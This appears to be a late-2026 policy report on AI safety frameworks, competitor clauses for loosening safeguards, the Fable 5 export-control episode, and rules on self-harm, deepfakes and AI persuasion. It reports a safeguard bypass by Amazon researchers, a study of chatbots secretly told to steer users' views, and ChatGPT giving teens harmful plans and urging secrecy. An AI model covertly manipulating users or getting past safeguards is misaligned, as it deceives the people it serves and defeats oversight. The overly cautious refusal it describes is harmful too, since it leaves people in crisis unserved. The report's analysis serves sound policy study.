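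His case is strongest for finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has moved toward his position by letting all Fable users search source code. Maintainers are overwhelmed by unreliable AI-written bug reports, and a working exploit is the quickest proof that a bug is real. This may be the best argument for his position on writing exploits, though he doesn't make it. It is a good reason to give exploit tools to the people who sort through these reports. Defense Access already lets open-source maintainers check whether a vulnerability is real, so they can get much of this benefit without the public getting the same tools.

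## Deciding whether weaker rivals justify weaker safeguards

Suppose an AI company blocks help with writing exploits, and a rival then releases an equally good model that gives this help to anyone. The first company is now turning away customers who can get the same help elsewhere. Several developers have clauses in their safety frameworks for this situation, which let them lower their safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

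Thirteen organizations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered competitors' models when judging risk, though some only implied that they did.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause, which the company added in April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, such as hacking or biology, if it meets four conditions:

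- It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards when the rival is another closed assistant. But users can remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any working filter would be more protective. With an open-weight rival, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk.

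In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an emergency, if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it loosened this condition considerably, saying it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government for regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Anthropic also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer.

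In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but still noted that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them. It also kept a narrower clause, under which it may protect a model's weights less strictly from theft if the model isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than loosening an assistant's filters, since a thief gains little by stealing weights no better than those anyone can download.

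Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test keeps two equally dangerous models below the critical level, because either could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

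### The rules in force in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the clause about lowering safeguards with commitments that depend on what rivals do. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic technical training making chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. But it says it can't commit to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own.

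Three of the policy's commitments depend on what competitors do. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
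| Strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The rewrite lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the old clause, it could loosen its safeguards only if it had reason to think a rival's were weaker, so it had to keep them in place when it was unsure. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. It can still choose to hold back, as it did in November when it paused the general release of new frontier models.

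Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic reverse this retreat from commitments to pause and replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones.

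OpenAI was still applying its framework in September 2026 while rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August because the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the framework's Critical level for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards.

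No developer appears to have invoked one of these clauses, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic fears that one developer will pause for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, and it said in its July policy that this had not yet happened. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgment, and its account of Astra describes tightening safeguards. But a company could loosen a restriction for competitive reasons without citing its clause, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

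### Why a developer might match a weaker rival

The basic argument for these clauses is that a safeguard isn't worth keeping if it no longer makes the world safer. If a wrongdoer can get the same help from a rival developer's model, the safeguards burden the careful developer without benefiting the public.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause while others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed at one date, such as 2023, doesn't account for how threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

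Safeguards can require a lot of computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. The same machines then do about a sixth less useful work, which is a serious disadvantage against a rival that doesn't monitor its models.

But that monitoring looks for dangerous behavior by the model itself, and OpenAI wasn't running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face. A rival's carelessness would not have made that break-in less harmful. The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards only works for misuse, where someone who gets blocked can go to the rival instead. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

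### What could go wrong

Williams and colleagues point out that a developer has to get three judgments right before it can safely use such a clause.

The developer has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. This is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have little more than benchmark scores and press releases, which can exaggerate the model's abilities, so it should run its own tests. For example, CAISI's private test didn't support Z.ai's flattering account of GLM-5.2's coding ability.

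The company also has to establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a rival's assistant won't show how closely the rival monitors accounts. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarizes an update to the International AI Safety Report, adds that outsiders struggle to verify companies' safety commitments.

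Both problems are much smaller when the rival's model is open-weight. A developer can download the model, remove its refusals and test it without a time limit, and someone who runs the model privately faces no hidden monitoring. The clauses therefore suit open-weight rivals better than closed ones, though their wording mostly doesn't distinguish between the two.

Finally, the developer has to show that lowering its safeguards won't raise the total risk. For misuse, this depends on GovAI's three conditions about awareness, switching and combining models. In the earlier break-in example, even after an open-weight model had caught up, the restriction still prevented 40.5 break-ins per year because half of the blocked people never switched. A developer that compared only the two models' abilities would have concluded that the restriction prevented none. Accidental harms, such as those from bad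 health advice, also grow with the number of people exposed, so a popular assistant can cause a lot of new harm by copying a careless rival's safeguards.

Even developers that make these judgments well can weaken each other's safeguards, because the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. If every developer promised, as OpenAI does, to keep stricter safeguards than its least careful rival, none could fall below that rival's present level. But a single developer without such a promise could lower that level, and the others may then follow.

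Safeguards can also erode gradually. If each new release added 5% to the misuse that existed at the time, and every developer considered 5% acceptable, ten releases would raise misuse by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A rule that capped misuse at 20% above a fixed starting point would stop the fourth release. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that use such clauses, calls this problem "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

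Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, whereas the AI clauses compare a model with the least safe existing ones. The clauses may also create legal risk, because a company that guarded against a danger and later stopped would struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

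### When a useless safeguard does harm

The main reply to these objections is that a safeguard that prevents nothing can also do harm. It blocks people like Hugging Face's incident responders, and it occupies staff who could be guarding against more dangerous misuse. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Any effort they spend blocking help that anyone can get from a downloadable model leaves less for blocking help that only Fable 5 can give.

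Another drawback of rigid promises is that companies may break them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

This reply is convincing for individual restrictions, but it doesn't justify a clause that covers a whole area such as hacking. An open-weight model that can read attack logs makes it pointless to restrict log analysis, but not to restrict help with breaking into power grids. Anthropic's original rule for vulnerability searches compared models at the right level, because it restricted only what other widely available models couldn't find. A developer that compares models task by task can remove a useless restriction without lowering its general standard, which gives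 its rivals less of an excuse to lower theirs.

The reply is also much stronger when the safeguard burdens users than when it only costs the company money. A company always has a financial reason to call its own safeguards useless, so it should need better evidence than its own opinion.

### A checklist for loosening

A developer that wants to loosen a restriction because of a rival's model should be able to show five things:

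1. Same capability. The other model does the restricted task about as well, on tests that its developer couldn't have trained for. A similar score for general ability isn't enough.
2. Same users. The people who would misuse the closed model can actually use the other one and probably would. The developer should check this separately for novices and experts.
3. Confirmed availability. Someone outside the company has obtained the model the way the public would and got it to do the task. Open-weight models are the more reliable comparison, because a closed rival can be patched or withdrawn overnight.
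4. Public notice. The developer announces what it has loosened, which model it compared and how it tested both, so that others can find mistakes. It can leave out details that would help an attacker.
5. A way back. The developer decides in advance what would make it restore the restriction, and keeps the old classifier ready.

OpenAI's clause covers confirmation and public notice, but it doesn't specifically address who uses each model or when OpenAI would restore its safeguards. A developer can prepare to restore them by keeping the old classifier running without blocking, to count the requests it would have stopped. If serious misuse among those requests rises, the developer can turn blocking back on within hours. But it can't take back answers already given, so this is poor protection where a single answer could be catastrophic.

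The developer should also repeat the comparison for each of its own new models. An open-weight model might match Fable 5 at some task and still be far behind Fable 5.2.

Applied to the evidence from late 2026, the checklist gives different answers for different requests.

| Kind of help | Does an open-weight model do it as well? | Could misusers use that model? | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
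| Reading the logs of an attack | Well enough for Hugging Face | Yes, but they gain little from this help | Loosen |
| Writing exploits from published fixes | GLM-5.3 can for Firefox, but closed models may be more reliable | Skilled attackers can, novices less certainly | Loosen for verified users, and test further |
| Breaking into well-secured networks without human help | No published evidence | Not applicable yet | Keep |
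| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | Nobody has measured this well | Unclear for novices | Keep |

### The Fable 5 export controls

Competition pressures developers to loosen their safeguards. In June 2026, the US government pushed Anthropic to tighten its safeguards over help that the company said much weaker models could already give.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and a way to exploit one of them.

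On Friday, June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the ban would also have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

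The administration justified the order on national security grounds, saying hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Its relations with Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

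The government first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic meanwhile trained its new classifier to block the Amazon technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

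Anthropic disputes that the technique exposed anything special. In the tests described earlier, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could do everything Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic described the work as routine defense that Fable 5 blocked only because its safety margin was wide. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it returned, and FAR.AI didn't find one in its tests the following month.

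These results are good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to gain from a reassuring answer. The results also depend on how much help the other models got, because a model can spot a known flaw more easily when a tester points it to the right code than when it has to search a large program.

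The government may also have worried that if simple prompts could get past the filter for routine work, better ones might reach the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The tests didn't measure that risk. It could justify a short investigation, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw the model for everyone for 19 days. Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. With such a standard, officials could have asked, before ordering a withdrawal, how much the technique added to what attackers already had.

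Based on the published evidence, the help that Amazon's researchers obtained would probably pass the first item on the checklist, yet Anthropic ended up restricting it more heavily. The order also didn't stop anyone from using Kimi K2.7, because US export controls don't restrict what people get from a Chinese company.

### Common minimum rules

If every developer had to meet the same minimum standard for safeguards, a careful developer wouldn't lose customers by meeting it. But a minimum standard only stops a race to the bottom if it covers the models that people would otherwise switch to.

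In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes one such minimum, a shared floor made up entirely of defenses that other developers already use. A company would struggle to argue that the standard is impractical when its competitors already meet each part of it. Developers would also have to match their rivals' good safeguards rather than copy their weak ones. Anthropic's commitment to adopt a competitor's better safeguard follows the same logic. But FAR.AI is a nonprofit and can't force anyone to comply, and some of the most useful defenses, such as classifiers on the developer's servers, don't protect a model that people download and run themselves.

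The EU AI Act has much more force. Since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law's strictest duties apply to models it classifies as posing systemic risk, based mostly on the computing power used to train them. Developers must test these models and reduce serious risks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model from these duties, so the law can reach large open-weight models, including Chinese ones offered in Europe. But the Commission can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

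Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's AI transparency law.

It isn't clear whether European rules allow competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a developer compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect its weights, but they found it less clear whether the code allows this for safeguards on what a model does. A developer that loosened its filters because of a rival might therefore have to defend that decision to the Commission, even if its own framework allowed it.

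The US government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Lawfare reported in October that an executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoids requiring licenses, but Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice because the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline ten days after the order, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

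When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the safeguards as well as the model, and Anthropic will tell them about significant jailbreaks it finds later. Early testing would be even more valuable for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix a problem after release. But developers have to agree to it, and Chinese companies have little reason to give the US government early access.

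On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to check against.

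Outside auditors could help with the verification problem GovAI described. A company won't show its safeguards to a competitor, but it might show them to an auditor, who could confirm that they meet the minimum without revealing how they work. Companies would then have less reason to assume their rivals' safeguards are inadequate. This works only if auditors publish enough of their findings for others to rely on and don't soften them to keep a client.

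The accord could cover some open-weight releases, since several of the six companies have published weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b and Meta with Llama 3.1. The six don't include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, or Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and proposes principles for legislation on frontier developers. Binding rules would protect Anthropic from being undercut by less careful American rivals, so the company has a commercial as well as a safety interest in them. Such rules could slow a race between closed developers over abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. They would do much less about the help people can already get from open-weight models such as Kimi or GLM, unless other governments adopted similar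 rules or restricted open releases.

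## Setting rules for self-harm, sexual content and persuasion

Progress in open-weight models is a poor reason to loosen rules on self-harm. Someone planning a cyberattack chooses a model that will help, but a teenager in distress usually types into whatever assistant is already on their phone. Few such teenagers would respond to a careful answer by looking for an open-weight model that gives a reckless one.

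### Why the size of the audience matters

For self-harm, the harm formula's share of blocked people who switch to an open-weight model is probably close to zero, but the number of people exposed is very large. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Suppose, with invented rates, that one user in 100,000 is vulnerable enough in a given week for a bad answer to be dangerous, and that a bad answer seriously harms 1% of those users. An assistant that gave bad answers to 700 million users would seriously harm 70 people a week. An open-weight model that answered just as badly but had 100,000 users would seriously harm about one person every two years.

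If 5% of the people who got a careful answer from the most popular assistant went looking for a reckless model, the assistant's rule would still prevent 95% of the harm. The developer of the most popular assistant therefore has the most reason to be careful, even if all of its competitors are careless.

The danger also depends less on how much the model knows. A model doesn't need expert knowledge to agree with someone's delusions or encourage them to keep a secret from their parents. A flat refusal can also be bad, because it may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Developers therefore have to write rules for how the assistant behaves in a conversation, as well as for what it withholds.

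Whether a downloadable alternative weakens a rule depends mostly on who chooses the model.

| What the rule limits | Who gets hurt | Who chooses the model | Does an open-weight alternative weaken the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | The user | The user, mostly out of habit | Very little |
| Sexual images of real people | The person pictured | The person making the image | Yes for determined people, less for impulsive ones |
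| A political campaign's persuasion bot | The voters who talk with it | The campaign | Yes, if the open-weight model persuades as well |
| An assistant secretly steering its users | The users | The company that runs it | No |

### Looser rules on opinions and adult content

OpenAI has published enough to show when most changes to ChatGPT were made. On February 12, 2025, it revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The revision adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model is causing significant harm, though the model should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI reasoned that progress needs a free exchange of information. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), dated November 20, 2026, repeats the commitment to "intellectual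 freedom".

The same revision allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts and barred the model from helping with targeted manipulation of political views, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

Also in February 2025, OpenAI removed warnings that told ChatGPT users when their content might break its terms. An employee who worked on model behavior said the change was meant to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*. Some complaints about ChatGPT were political. David Sacks, who later became President Trump's AI czar, had said in 2023 that it "was programmed to be woke". *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* (2025) reports that a company spokesperson denied any link between the removal and the Model Spec and said the model's answers would stay the same.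 The removal may have made ChatGPT seem less restrictive without changing what it would do.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica for verified adults" by December. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He presented the change as respecting adult users, according to Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

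OpenAI postponed the launch of this adult mode to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again without setting a new date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI said it had more important work to do, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from late March that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, investors and advisors.

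TechSpot contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, a competitor that already had looser guardrails and a "Spicy" mode. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to announce an adult mode, but it wasn't enough to make the company release one.

An adult who hears a good argument for an unpopular policy is in little danger and has a strong claim to hear it. This is a reason to loosen rules on opinions regardless of rivals or open-weight models. Erotica for adults is similar in principle, but the developer has to know which users are adults.

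### Tighter rules for minors and people in distress

OpenAI tightened its rules for minors while it was planning to loosen them for adults. On September 16, 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would stop "flirtatious talk" with users under 18 and add guardrails around suicide. The company said it put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom because the technology was new and powerful and minors needed significant protection, according to *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18* (2025).

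OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, banned using the company's services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for users of any age.

On December 18, 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, reasoning that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous substances, body image and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The assistant should offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek help from people they trust. If someone is in immediate danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services.

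OpenAI next launched a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, on August 18, 2026. It adds restrictions on suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual conversations. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, Ortutay (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy said the company wanted to avoid both talking down to teenagers and exposing them to unsuitable material. The teen version is also not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user or that it is conscious. OpenAI looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety protections* (2026), and a filter for dangerous facts would miss those cues.

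Ortutay also describes a watchdog group's 2025 tests in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behavior and then gave them detailed, personalized plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Anyone testing these safeguards should read the whole answer, because a warning does little good if harmful advice follows it.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give teenagers less information about weapons and security systems. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". This is a wide safety margin, but only for teenagers. *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company would also limit reconstructions of past mass attacks and strengthen protections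 against violence for everyone.

### Deciding who is a minor

OpenAI estimates users' ages from clues such as the kinds of questions they ask, rather than checking everyone's age. The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout* says the company introduced this system worldwide in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, people who seem to be under 18, or say they are between 13 and 17, automatically get the teen version. The company said in December 2025 that unclear cases would also get teen protections and that adults would have ways to verify their age.

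Sorting people by age is easier than finding rare attackers. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, including 10 million teenagers, and its age estimate identifies 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The teen version would have 9 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults, so two-thirds of its users would be teenagers. If a classifier for bioweapons requests had the same error rates, almost everyone it flagged would be innocent, because so few users are attackers.

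The mistakes are also easier to correct, because an adult in the wrong group can prove their age, whereas a virologist can't prove from a single prompt that their purpose is harmless. However, some adults will dislike handing over identity documents, and the million teenagers the estimate missed would still have the adult version. The basic self-harm protections therefore have to work for everyone. Adults in crisis, whom an age check can't identify, need them too.

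### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there were already dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, coaching people to harm themselves, and helping to plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities about personal matters.

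The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading people about how well it tests its product. OpenAI probably couldn't defend itself by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same bad advice, because the claims concern what OpenAI sold and what it told its customers. The states also say that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

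OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry. The claims against the company are still allegations, and Fortune notes that all of them may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August. But the states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

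OpenAI began tightening these rules more than a year before the suits, so the suits can't explain most of the changes, but they make it much riskier for the company to loosen the rules now. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media. The settlement resolved claims from nearly every state and required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

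Legal pressure can also make a company too cautious. A developer that fears a lawsuit over one terrible conversation may end every conversation that mentions suicide. This would look safe in a refusal test, but it would cut off people who wanted to talk about a bereavement or learn how to help a friend. A better test would have clinicians judge whole conversations by whether the person was likely to be safer afterward.

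### Sexual deepfakes after four years of open image models

Sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) are a useful test of the claim that downloadable models make restrictions pointless. People have been able to download capable image models since Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022. Images from an old model are good enough to humiliate someone, so open-weight models caught up years ago for this purpose.

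OpenAI hasn't dropped its ban in response to open-weight models. Its October 2025 policy, three years after Stable Diffusion, prohibited "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". Even when Altman promised erotica, he said ChatGPT wouldn't become a porn generator, TechSpot reported. Grok, another closed service, was more permissive about sexual content in general, but its looser rules look more like an attempt to stand out from other assistants than a response to open-weight models.

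The fact that OpenAI has kept its ban doesn't prove that the ban works, since a company would also keep it to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Bengio and colleagues say that this kind of abuse is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Without such data, nobody can count the images the bans have prevented.

Whether a ban is worth keeping depends partly on how many of the people it blocks switch to an open-weight model. Suppose a service blocks 10,000 people a year who try to make a sexual image of someone they know. The ban stops 8,000 of them if 2,000 switch, but only 1,000 if 9,000 switch. A boy who wants to embarrass a classmate may try the app on his phone and give up when it refuses, while someone with a long-standing obsession will probably find another tool.

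Even the lower figure would justify the ban, because the ban blocks so few legitimate requests. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a sexual image of a person who hasn't agreed to it, whereas a security tester has a good reason to ask for attack code. The difficult cases include swimwear advertisements, medical images, and images of adults who have consented but can't prove it. A developer can reduce mistakes in these cases without abandoning the ban.

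A closed service can also intervene when users seek prohibited material, whereas someone running a model at home gets no such intervention. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced warning screens for ChatGPT users who seek material that sexualizes children. The screens direct them to specialist support, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behavior and pointing people toward help.

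On the same day, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and scores them for human reviewers. Selected companies can use it for free. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. If reviewers had previously received 1,000 flagged images, 300 of them abusive, they would now receive 520, still including 300 abusive ones. A platform that checks uploads this way doesn't need to know which model made an image, so the classifier is still useful when the image came from an open-weight model.

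### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is harder to restrict because people constantly use it for good purposes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how persuasive AI has become.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching sessions in which debaters practiced against the AI reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it.

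The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the human limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making false claims.

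In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, talking with a professional fundraiser, or having an unrelated chat. Those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had the unrelated chat, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers surveyed participants from the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the donation conversations on a new decision to give.

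### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These participants were paid to have a long conversation about a subject the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes.

The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

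Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, hidden persuasion had a barely detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

This is partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot did mention basic income briefly, it typically used 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The weakness of these brief mentions fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information.

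Even so, compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, users rated theirs as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A determined company might be more persuasive than this, because it could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, and its users wouldn't know they were in a study. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so an election between well-known candidates would probably be harder to influence.

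### Limits that fit the evidence

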